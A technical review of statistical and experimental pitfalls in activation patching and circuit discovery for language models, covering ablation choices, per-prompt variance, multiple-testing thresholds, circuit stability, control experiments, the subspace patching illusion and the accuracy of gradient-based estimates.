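- *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts that teach a model to add 1 to every sum. Ablating selected heads with zeros, means or values chosen for each example always had the same result. Accuracy on the altered sums fell to 0%, and accuracy on ordinary addition rose to 100%.

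Li and Subramani likewise used zero ablation for their main results and report that their conclusions still held with mean ablation.

The choice of replacement value matters more when an experiment replaces almost everything outside a small circuit. *Circuit Condensation* found circuits by patching from corrupted prompts, then tested them with mean ablation. On the Python docstring task, a 64-edge circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-3B both scored 0.00, while a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The circuits that withstood other replacement values generally kept most of the model's edges. The paper says this pattern is consistent with sensitivity increasing as an experiment ablates more edges.

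The replacement value can also affect how individual heads rank. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads in GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one alone, and measured how well the ranking identified backup heads on IOI prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with means. The paper's own method, which accounts for the ablation of other heads, scored 0.941 to 0.974 across all the replacements tested, so using a better-suited test mattered more here than finding the best replacement value.

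A second replacement value can be uninformative if it breaks the model completely. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether circuits work better on the band of inputs used to extract them. It found a small advantage with resampling, no significant advantage with means, and almost none with zeros. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations, not from real specialisation.

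The zero-ablation result is weak support for this because accuracy in the larger models was at most 0.02 on every band, which left almost no room for a difference. The mean-ablation result is more informative, but the paper notes that the shared core of the circuits, which it used as the baseline for measuring the advantage, also collapsed in the larger models.

### Patching several layers at once

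In their study of factual recall, Meng and colleagues patched a sliding window of adjacent layers instead of one layer at a time. With a window of five, the effect plotted at layer 4 is the joint effect of restoring layers 2 to 6. A peak there is therefore evidence that these five layers matter together, and it doesn't isolate the contribution of layer 4.

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the window contributes to such peaks. In GPT-2 XL, they restored the MLP output at the last subject token one layer at a time, then added up the effects of the layers in each window. If the layers contributed independently, this sum would match the effect of restoring the whole window at once. As in the original study, they corrupted the prompts with Gaussian noise and measured effects in probability.

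| Window size | Peak of the joint effect, relative to the peak of the summed effects |
|---|---|
| 3 layers | 1.40 |
| 5 layers | 1.75 |
| 10 layers | 1.59 |

The single-layer plot had only a weak peak, at layer 15. Across other combinations of corruption, metric and window size, patching the layers in a window together typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than summing their single-layer effects.

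Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations. Restoring a whole window may stop corrupted information from passing through those layers, which restoring a single layer cannot do. Alternatively, the layers may jointly perform a computation that none can perform alone. They test neither explanation directly.

The metric may also contribute to the gap. When the right answer starts out unlikely, probability exaggerates larger effects, so restoring two layers together can raise the probability by more than the sum of their separate gains, even if their effects on the logit are additive. The gap also appeared with other metrics, so this cannot be the whole explanation, but it is a reason to compare the effects using logit difference.

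Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows of layers only if the individual effects seem small. Small effects can also result from the corruption method. Li and Janson repeated the factual recall experiment with a trained constant in place of the subject's token embeddings. Patching windows of five attention layers at the last token of the prompt then recovered at most 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% under Gaussian noise. Attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% when patched alone, so detecting them did not require a window.

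## Results per prompt, averages and uncertainty

An average over prompts may not match the result on any single prompt. If a patch fully restores the answer on half of the prompts and does nothing on the rest, its mean score is 0.5. The component may carry all of the information in one kind of sentence and none in another, but the mean alone could suggest that it carries half in every sentence.

Scores for individual prompts need no extra runs, because the experimenter can compute them from the same outputs. A per-prompt report could include the following:

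| What to report | What it can show |
|---|---|
| A histogram, or one point per prompt | Whether the prompts fall into separate groups |
| The median, the quartiles and a low percentile such as the 5th | What a typical prompt looks like, and how bad the bad cases are |
| The lowest-scoring prompts, in full | Whether the failures have something in common |
| Separate results for each template or type of input | Whether the average depends on the mix of prompts |
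| The number of prompts, and how many the researchers excluded | How precise the average is, and which prompts it covers |

### The IOI circuit on individual prompts

Miller and colleagues also scored the IOI circuit on each prompt separately, using nearly the same test as Wang and colleagues. The share of the logit difference that the circuit kept varied widely. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, was up to 50 percentage points wide, and several outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

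The circuit also scored systematically higher on BABA sentences than on ABBA sentences, which differ in the order of the first two names. A stands for the indirect object and B for the subject, and the last letter stands for the answer. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bag to" is a BABA sentence, and the version that begins "When Mary and John" is ABBA.

When a circuit scores differently on different types of prompt, its average depends on the mix of prompts in the dataset. If a circuit scored 100% on BABA sentences and 70% on ABBA sentences, its average would be 85% on an even mix and 94% on a mix with four BABA sentences for every ABBA sentence.

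Miller and colleagues recommend evaluating both the average case and the worst case. They argue that a good circuit should have low variance across prompts, because otherwise very high scores on some prompts may offset very low scores on others in the average. The worst score in a sample is hard to compare between papers, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an extreme prompt. Reporting a low percentile instead avoids most of this problem. Neither figure reveals failures on inputs that the dataset leaves out. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who found that the IOI circuit can fail systematically on benign inputs.

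### Averaging before or after dividing

Faithfulness is a ratio, so the experimenter can average the logit differences and then divide, or divide for each prompt and then average. In this made-up example, the two methods give very different answers:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ full model | Circuit − full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 75% | −1 |
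| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000% | 0.9 |
| Mean | 2.7 | 2.33 | 383% | −0.37 |

The ratio of the means is 2.33 / 2.7, or 86%, while the mean of the ratios is 383%. The third prompt accounts for nearly all of the discrepancy, even though the circuit is closer to the full model on that prompt than on the other two. The median ratio, 75%, best describes a typical prompt here.

Wang and colleagues calculated their figure of 87% as a ratio of means. When Miller and colleagues averaged the ratios instead, they got substantially higher percentages.

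The ratio of means is itself a weighted average of the individual ratios. If Mᵢ is the full model's logit difference on prompt i and rᵢ is the circuit's ratio on that prompt, then

ratio of means = Σ Mᵢrᵢ / Σ Mᵢ

The first two prompts in the example each get 49% of the weight, and the third gets 1%. This weighting makes sense if the question is how much of the model's total preference the circuit reproduces, but it lets errors cancel. For example, circuit values of 7 and 1 give 100% when the full-model values are 4 and 4.

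The mean of ratios makes sense if every prompt should count equally and the full model's logit difference is far from zero on all of them. IOI datasets don't reliably meet the second condition. GPT-2 small gives the wrong name a higher logit in 0.7% of sentences, so a large dataset will probably include some with a logit difference close to zero. If the full model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 3, the score is 30,000%. If the full model's difference is −0.1 and the circuit's is 1, the score is −1,000%, even though the circuit gives the right name the higher logit. The normalised patching effect has the same weakness.

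Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider this kind of variation largely benign. They measure unfaithfulness as the ratio's distance from 1 and trace extremely poor scores to prompts on which the full model's behaviour is weak. This probably explains the most extreme outliers that Miller and colleagues found. It explains the wide interquartile range less convincingly, because a few extreme values barely affect quartiles. The gap between BABA and ABBA sentences also appeared with both orders of averaging.

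A scatter plot of the circuit's logit difference against the full model's avoids division. Excluding prompts with small denominators also works, but the result covers only prompts on which the model gives one answer a clearly higher logit than the other, so the paper should state the cutoff.

### Detection thresholds in a sweep

In a sweep, researchers must also determine which of many components have a real effect. Zhang and Nanda use a threshold of two standard deviations from the mean effect, which is based on how much the heads differ from one another. It does not account for sampling error, which is how much a head's average effect would change with a new sample of prompts.

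The threshold therefore depends on the other heads. Suppose one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads has an effect of 1, five have an effect of 0.15, and the rest have none. The threshold is about 0.19, so the rule detects only the strongest head. If that head had no effect, the threshold would fall to 0.06 and the rule would detect the other five. If 29 heads had equally large effects and the rest had none, the rule would detect nothing. And if every difference between heads were normally distributed noise, it would still detect six or seven of the 144.

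The experimenter can estimate the standard error of a head's mean effect by dividing the standard deviation of the effect across prompts by the square root of the number of prompts. For example, if the mean effect is 0.02 and the standard deviation across 500 independent prompts is 0.3, the standard error is about 0.013. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.006 to 0.046, so the data are consistent with a mean effect of zero.

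Testing many components makes false positives likely. If no component had a real effect, separate tests at the 5% level would still flag about 7 of 144 heads, 108 of 2,160 head-and-position pairs, or 1,625 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests. For 144 heads, this raises the required effect from about 2 standard errors to about 3.6. Methods that control the false discovery rate (the expected share of false positives among the detections) are less strict and usually miss fewer real effects.

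Few heads have an effect of exactly zero, so with enough prompts nearly all of them would be statistically significant. A sweep therefore needs a minimum effect size as well as a significance test. The largest measured effects tend to be overestimates, because they rank highest partly by chance. Measuring the selected heads again on new prompts removes this bias.

Some automated searches try to account for sampling error with the bootstrap, which creates many new datasets by drawing prompts from the original one with replacement. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes a filter that keeps edges whose scores consistently have the same sign. For τ bootstrap datasets, it calculates the interval

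mean score ± z × (standard deviation of the bootstrap scores / √τ)

This interval is too narrow to represent sampling error. Each bootstrap score is already an average over a whole dataset, so the standard deviation of these scores estimates the standard error. Dividing it by √τ makes the interval shrink with more bootstrap datasets, even without new prompts. With 100 bootstrap datasets, the interval is a tenth of the proper width. The filter may still help select edges, but a paper shouldn't present these intervals as 95% confidence intervals for an edge's effect on new prompts.

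### Bounds that allow repeated checking

An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the experimenter chose the number of prompts in advance. Researchers often look at the results after a few hundred prompts and then decide whether to continue. If they stop as soon as the interval looks favourable, they have had several chances to get a favourable interval by luck, so the real error rate exceeds 5%.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a method that allows for this. The experimenter first states the estimand, the exact quantity that the experiment is trying to estimate:

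θ = E[Y(X, I)]

Here X is a prompt pair from a stated distribution, I is an intervention from another stated distribution, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. For activation patching, Y is the normalised patching effect, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. If the experiment tests one fixed set of heads, I is always the same.

The choice of interventions can greatly change the result. In one of Asiaee's experiments, a small image classifier kept 256 of the 512 units in a hidden layer. It agreed with the original network in 99% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being replaced by its value from another image, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%.

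Asiaee then replaces the ordinary confidence interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has at least a 95% chance of containing θ at every sample size at once. The experimenter can therefore check the results after each prompt and stop at any time. A simple version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only the range of the scores. At 2,000 prompts, the ordinary Hoeffding interval is ±0.030, and the version that allows repeated checking is ±0.070.

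A second version is much narrower when the scores vary little. For each candidate value m of the mean, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that m is wrong. Each prompt multiplies the gambler's capital by 1 + λ(Y − m), where the bet λ depends only on earlier results. If m is the true mean, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The method rules out every m for which the capital reaches 20, and the remaining values form the interval. In the IOI experiment, this interval was about ±0.005 at 2,000 prompts.

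Asiaee restored sets of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small and recorded how many prompts it took to establish that the mean recovery was at least 0.90 or 0.95:

| Heads | Estimated recovery | Prompts for 0.90, Hoeffding | Prompts for 0.90, betting | Prompts for 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | More than 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | More than 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
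| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

With the Hoeffding version, 2,000 prompts were not enough to establish 0.95 for any set. At ±0.005, the intervals for 9, 11 and 13 heads overlap almost completely, so these results alone do not show that the extra heads help. Testing two sets on the same prompts and calculating an interval for the difference would often give a more precise comparison. For a scan of many components, Asiaee recommends a Bonferroni correction alongside the uncorrected estimates.

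Limiting the recovery score to 1 hides any overshoot, so a circuit that doubles the logit difference on every prompt gets a perfect score without matching the full model. In the earlier example, the same limit would reduce the mean ratio from 383% to 83%. Asiaee argues that limiting scores is often acceptable because extreme values can come from out-of-distribution interventions. That is reasonable for an average, but the paper should also show the original scores.

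A bound on the mean does little to constrain the worst case, since a mean of 0.95 is compatible with complete failure on one prompt in 20. If the experimenter instead scores each prompt as, for example, 1 when recovery is between 0.8 and 1.2 and 0 otherwise, the same method gives a lower bound on the proportion of prompts on which the circuit works. The guarantee still covers only the stated prompt distribution, so an interval from 15 IOI templates does not apply to a sixteenth.

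### Do new prompts give the same circuit?

Even when a circuit's score is precise, another sample of prompts might have produced a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this on IOI, subject-verb agreement and date-range prompts in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They created 100 bootstrap datasets, ran the whole circuit search on each, and measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of the two. They also tried new datasets, paraphrases and different search settings.

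The circuits were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes. Part of the instability came from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact patching effect of every edge on individual IOI prompts and found that it varied widely between prompts. The gradient-based approximations that most searches use added more noise. Selecting edges with a cutoff then amplifies small differences, because an edge just above the cutoff in one sample may fall just below it in the next. They recommend routine bootstrap resampling and reporting how stable the circuit is.

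*CIRCUS* (2026) builds a circuit for one prompt under many pruning settings and scores each edge by the fraction of settings that keep it. A high score means that keeping the edge does not depend on the exact pruning cutoff, but the score gives no information about other prompts.

Wu and colleagues reduce some of the noise by changing how the search scores edges. The standard method, EAP-IG, moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K small steps and calculates a gradient gₖ at each. For an activation a, the two scores are:

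EAP-IG: (a_K − a₀) × (1/K) Σ gₖ

CEAP, their method: Σ gₖ × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Suppose the activation changes by 1 during one of 10 steps, and the gradient there is 1. At every other step, both the change and the gradient are 0. The true effect is 1. CEAP gives this value, but EAP-IG gives 0.1. Wu and colleagues ran both methods on four separate samples of 1,000 prompts. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

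Better scoring did not remove the differences between templates. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within each group and almost none across groups. The researchers argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, since people can phrase a task in countless ways.

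However, low overlap does not prove that the model uses different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a copying task. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and must output the target. In each condition, the words came from one of four training-data frequency bands or from a control mixture. Running the ACDC search on three independent datasets per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits. Each dataset had 1,050 prompts for finding the circuit and a separate 225 for testing it.

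| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on another dataset from the same band, relative to its own | Transfer of band-specific edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.990 | 81% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.998 | 93% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.999 | 96% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 1.004 | 94% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 1.017 | 97% |

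Edges found in different frequency bands overlap by 0.366, but two searches within the same band overlap by only 0.385, so the low overlap between bands is not strong evidence of specialisation. The last column shows how much edges found in only one band contribute when added to the edges shared by all conditions. In Pythia 1.4B, these edges raised accuracy on other bands by 97% as much as on their own. For the four larger models, edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy missing when only edges shared by all five were used. The same tests detected the difference in small transformers that the researchers had trained to use two different rules.

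The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands were 92.1% accurate on higher-frequency words, while circuits from the higher-frequency bands were only 71.7% accurate on lower-frequency words. The paper attributes this to the larger size of the low-frequency circuits, and the pattern did not hold for subject-verb agreement. Still, a researcher who used only common words would have found a circuit that works worse on rare ones. The study also kept the prompt structure fixed, so it does not rule out real differences between templates.

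Differences between circuits sometimes accompany differences in performance. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand, from 1 to 8. For each group, it ranked more than 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2B by importance, then compared the rankings. Linking groups with a rank correlation of at least 0.6 gave about five clusters, including one where the first operand was longer and one where the second was longer. Swapping the operands' lengths sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A single circuit for "addition" would average over these groups.

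The number of clusters depends on the cutoff, since a correlation cutoff of 0.4 put all 64 groups in one cluster. Repeating the search within each group would show how much correlation to expect from the same type of problem. The correlation with accuracy also doesn't show that the differences between circuits cause the errors.

Pooling models can mislead in the same way as pooling prompts. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the share of edges common to all conditions correlated with circuit size at 0.96 when the five models were pooled, but at only 0.01 on average within each model. For 47 of 80 pairs of structural and functional measures, the pooled correlation reversed or disappeared within individual models.

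## Controls and sanity checks

A patching experiment can produce a convincing heat map even if the code patches the wrong position, the model cannot do the task, or any disturbance of similar size would have had the same effect. A control is a comparison that should expose one of these problems.

Some of the controls in the table come from published recommendations, and the others are ordinary experimental practice. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) gives a checklist for experiments that remove blocks from a network. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) recommends extra evidence when an experiment patches a single direction in activation space. Li and Subramani propose testing circuits for consistency and specificity.

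| Stage | Check | Error it can catch | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Measure accuracy without patching | The model cannot do the task | Ordinary practice |
| Before | Compare the clean and corrupted outputs | The corruption leaves the answer intact | Ordinary practice |
| Before | Patch a run into itself | The code changes more than it should | Ordinary practice |
| During | Patch positions that cannot matter | The code patches the wrong position | Ordinary practice |
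| During | Copy in a state from an unrelated prompt | Any replacement would have the same effect | Ordinary practice |
| During | Apply a shuffled change of the same size | The location is fragile, whatever the component does | Kousar and Zia |
| After | Remove random components, matched in number and type | Removing any similar set would do the same damage | Li and Subramani |
| After | Remove other tasks' circuits | The components serve every task | Li and Subramani |
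| After | Test on new prompts | The result fits only the prompts used to find it | Ordinary practice |
| After | Remove the part of a direction that no later layer reads | The patch works through a route the model does not use | Makelov and colleagues |
| After | Repeat some gradient estimates with exact patching | The approximation is wrong | Ordinary practice |

### Before the sweep

If a model can barely perform a task, there is little behaviour to localise. In one of Li and Subramani's tasks, five models judged whether a logical expression was true or false. They scored between 57% and 88%. Guessing gives 50%, so reducing the weakest model to guessing would lower its accuracy by only 7 percentage points. Li and Subramani also tracked circuits through the training of OLMo-2-1B, but found the effect of removing them hard to interpret because accuracy was near chance for most of training.

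The experimenter should compare the clean and corrupted outputs on each prompt, because a patch has little to restore if the corruption hardly changes the output.

Patching a run into itself should leave the output unchanged except for rounding. When Kousar and Zia ran their code without an intervention, the predictions were identical and the KL divergence was 0.0000008. This check cannot detect a patch that the code never applies, since that also leaves the output unchanged. Copying the clean residual stream into the corrupted run at every position of one layer can detect this failure. The result should match the clean output, because everything after that layer depends only on those values.

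### Unrelated positions and states

Some patches in a sweep must have no effect. Examples are patches at positions before the first token that differs between the two prompts, and patches after the last layer at any position except the final one. A clear effect in either place means the code has an error.

Patching in an activation from an unrelated prompt tests whether the content of the patch matters. In the landmark experiment, the researcher could copy an activation from a prompt about the Brandenburg Gate into the Colosseum run. If this moves the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" as far as the Eiffel Tower activation does, the Eiffel Tower patch may only have removed information about the Colosseum.

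An unrelated activation may also change the model by more or less than the original patch does. Kousar and Zia controlled for size in MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process image patches as a sequence. They replaced each block's output with its mean, which changes every channel (coordinate) of the output by some amount. Their size-matched null shuffles these changes across channels, so the overall change has the same size and enters at the same place but no longer corresponds to what the block computed. The content effect is the difference between the damage from the real changes and the damage from the shuffled ones.

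The test used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with ten shuffles per block. Two image models without Mamba blocks, Swin-T and DeiT-Small, served as positive controls to confirm that the test can detect content effects.

| Model | Mean accuracy loss from removing one block (percentage points) | Largest excess of real over shuffled damage | Content effects relative to damage |
|---|---|---|---|
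| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 4.2 | 0.91 |

In MambaVision-T, removing the most damaging block lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, but the shuffled change at the same location lowered it by about 1.3. An ordinary ablation study would have ranked this block as the most important. The shuffled result suggests that the model is sensitive to changes at that location, regardless of what the block computes.

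In the last column, content effects relative to the damage were about as large in MambaVision-T as in Swin-T, so the two models differ mainly in that removing one MambaVision-T block does little harm. The content of the blocks mattered more when Kousar and Zia removed several together. Removing all six attention blocks caused a drop of 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for shuffled changes that kept the alignment between blocks.

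A shuffling null can give misleading results. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, shuffling caused a 10.1-point drop, while real ablation caused a drop of only 1.4 points. Shuffling can move large values into channels that are normally small, so Kousar and Zia also used a null that keeps each value in its channel but randomly flips signs. The measured effect also depends on the number of shuffles. In the first block of Swin-T, the content effect was 1.65 points with one shuffle and 0.32 with ten.

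The same control could work for patching between prompts, by shuffling the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. It seems more useful for noising, where almost any disturbance can lower the score. In denoising, a shuffled difference is unlikely to restore a specific answer, so most results would pass the control easily.

### The subspace patching illusion

Researchers sometimes patch one direction instead of a whole component, because models seem to represent many features as directions in activation space. If v is a vector of length 1, the patch changes only the part of the activation that lies along v:

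patched = destination + (v · source − v · destination) v

Makelov and colleagues show that patching a subspace can change the output through a pathway the model does not normally use. Suppose a component outputs two numbers. The first is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on both prompts, but later layers would add it to the logit difference if it changed. The clean activation is then (2, 0) and the corrupted one is (0, 0).

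| Patch into the corrupted run | Resulting activation | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| First number only | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Second number only | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Whole component | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction, v = (1, 1)/√2 | (1, 1) | 1 |

The clean activation's projection onto the diagonal is √2 and the corrupted activation's is 0, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1). The first number varies between the runs but doesn't affect the output. Patching along the diagonal uses that variation to change the second number, which can affect the output but is normally inactive. A researcher who tested only the diagonal would conclude that the model stores the relevant information there, although the component contributes nothing to the difference between the two runs.

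Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small, using pairs of IOI prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has the intended effect on the output. The percentages below show how much of the logit difference each patch removed. Above 100%, the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

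| Patch at the last token | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that the MLP's output weights cancel. Removing it eliminated most of the effect, even though this part does nothing by itself. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. (For the residual stream, the researchers used the part that the name movers' query weights ignore as a stand-in for the disconnected part.)

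All of these results come from prompts that were not used to train the direction, so testing on new prompts would not have exposed the problem. The researchers also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction with an even stronger effect. A trained direction can therefore control the output even in a component that has learned nothing relevant.

The same pattern appeared in factual recall. For 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, patching along a trained MLP direction could change the recalled fact, while patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. Makelov and colleagues also prove that each such patch is equivalent to a small edit to the MLP's weights. This may explain an earlier finding by Peter Hase and colleagues that editing a fact can work in layers that do not appear to store it.

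Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, through which all the relevant information must pass, and collecting evidence beyond the model's final output. In the IOI task, they showed that activations along their residual stream direction differ between the two name orders and that the S-inhibition heads write to this direction, as expected from the published circuit.

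Makelov et al. (2023) expect the subspace patching illusion to be common, but their argument is informal. An MLP in a typical transformer has four times as many internal dimensions as the residual stream, so its output weights must map at least three quarters of them to zero. An unused MLP between two important components can therefore contain both an active direction that doesn't affect the output and a dormant direction that would affect it if activated.

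In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others argue that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under this definition, and that the examples found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. (Geiger co-wrote both papers.) If the reply is right, failing the check does not prove that a direction is spurious, but it is still a good reason to look for independent evidence of how the model writes and reads that direction.

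### Random components and other tasks

Removing any large set of components is likely to damage a model, so a drop in accuracy says little without a comparison. Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set from outside it that has the same number of heads, MLP blocks or neurons. They define necessity as

(accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

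Circuits were found on 1,000 prompts per task, and accuracy was measured on 200 others. Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks had an average necessity of 0.56 with EAP-IG and 0.11 with RelP, which modifies how gradients pass through the nonlinear parts of the model. With mean ablation instead of zero ablation, the averages were 0.59 for EAP-IG and 0.14 for RelP.

Matching by type is difficult when a circuit includes most components of one type. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and MLP blocks make up over 90% of its EAP-IG circuits. A circuit with 20 of these blocks would leave only six for the random set.

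The specificity gap is the damage from removing a task's own circuit minus the average damage from removing the other tasks' circuits. For heads and blocks found with EAP-IG, the gap rose only from 0.7 percentage points under zero ablation to 1.6 under mean ablation. With RelP, it rose from 5.4 to 6.9. Neuron circuits had much larger gaps under zero ablation, at 29.4 points with EAP-IG and 26.8 with RelP. However, removing the neuron circuit for IOI did not change accuracy on that task.

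The circuits of heads and blocks depended more on the search method than on the task. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks.

Consistency can also depend on which components are counted. The median coverage of 88.6% for heads and blocks included every component that appeared in at least half of the single-example circuits. When Li and Subramani kept only the components that appeared in every example's circuit, the mean coverage fell to 38.5%.

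Comparisons between tasks can also mislead, because different texts require the model to predict different kinds of token. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, compared mathematics solutions with encyclopedia articles. They moved the outputs of early or late layers 20% of the way towards their average and measured accuracy on the token three positions ahead. In Qwen2.5-7B, early layers seemed to matter more relative to late layers for mathematics than for encyclopedia articles, by 0.025 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1.

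Spaces explain this result. They made up 8.1% of the tokens to predict in the mathematics text but only 2.5% in the encyclopedia text. Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a space much more often, which improved their accuracy on spaces. The apparent early-layer effect in Qwen was 0.518 for spaces alone and reversed to −0.025 when spaces were excluded. A cross-task control therefore needs either separate results for each token type or tasks with similar answers.

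### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

Researchers often choose between circuits by their faithfulness scores. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how often the score favours the worse of two circuits of the same size. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts using KL divergence. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model, with resampled activations outside the circuit. (On the date-range task, they counted valid later years instead.)

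Across four automated search methods and four language-model tasks, faithfulness with resampling gave the better score to the circuit with worse answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. In those pairs, the gap in answer quality was mostly small, averaging 0.87 to 1.96 percentage points depending on the search method. With 100 test prompts, one percentage point is one prompt, so sampling error probably accounts for some of these reversals. KL divergence and answer agreement also measure different things, so they can rank circuits differently even without sampling error.

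Geng and colleagues also made circuits by swapping components in and out of published ones. Of the 2,879 reversals under resampling on the language-model tasks, 333 were larger failures, with a loss of at least 5 points. On the date-range task, zero ablation gave the worse circuit the higher score in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. The answer test still used resampling, so this result partly reflects the difference between the two ways of replacing activations.

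Using several metrics together did not always identify the better circuit. KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all ranked the worse circuit above the better one in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between automatically discovered circuits on the language-model tasks.

Geng and colleagues suggest that replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, and that this disrupts some circuits more than others. They selected 100 pairs of circuits whose incorrect ranking persisted on new prompts, then restored some of the full model's original signals outside both circuits. In 96 pairs, at least one such restoration corrected the ranking on both the original and the new prompts. This supports their explanation, but they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so interpreting the 96 successes also requires knowing how often the same search reverses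 a correct ranking.

A researcher choosing between circuits can report answer agreement on new prompts alongside the faithfulness score. Treating small differences in either measure as ties would also avoid many cases where the two measures rank the circuits in opposite orders.

### Checking gradient estimates

Attribution patching multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the metric, so its estimate is exact only if the metric changes linearly with the activation. For example, if the metric is a² and the patch changes a from 0 to 2, the true effect is 4, but the estimate is 0 because the gradient at a = 0 is 0.

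Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching estimates with exact patching in models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was 18% of the range of true effects for GPT-2 on IOI, and between 7% and 69% across all 14 combinations of model and task. For tasks other than IOI, they corrupted prompts by replacing one token with a random one, so those errors may not apply to carefully matched prompts.

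An error of this kind can remove a head from a circuit. On GPT-2's IOI task, head 4.11 had the seventh-largest effect under exact patching, but the approximation underestimated it by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. (Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate token head, but Wang and colleagues classified it as a previous token head.)

Zhang and Wang propose a correction that also accounts for how the gradient changes along the patch:

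corrected estimate = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation, g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. In the example above, the correction adds ½ × 2 × 2² = 4 and gives the exact effect. For GPT-2 on the IOI task, the correction reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and dividing the patch into five steps reduced it to 3%. But for Pythia-410M on the IOI task, the one-step correction increased the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps reduced it to 18%.

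A large correction relative to the original estimate can be a sign that the estimate is inaccurate. In Pythia-410M, flagging components where the ratio of correction to estimate exceeded 0.3 caught 89% of those with errors above 50%. However, this threshold flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

Exact patching is the more direct check, and the experimenter should use it on the highest-ranked estimates and a random sample of the others. Checking only the top 20 heads would have missed head 4.11. For a model with 144 heads, patching every head exactly may be simpler.

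### What the checks leave open

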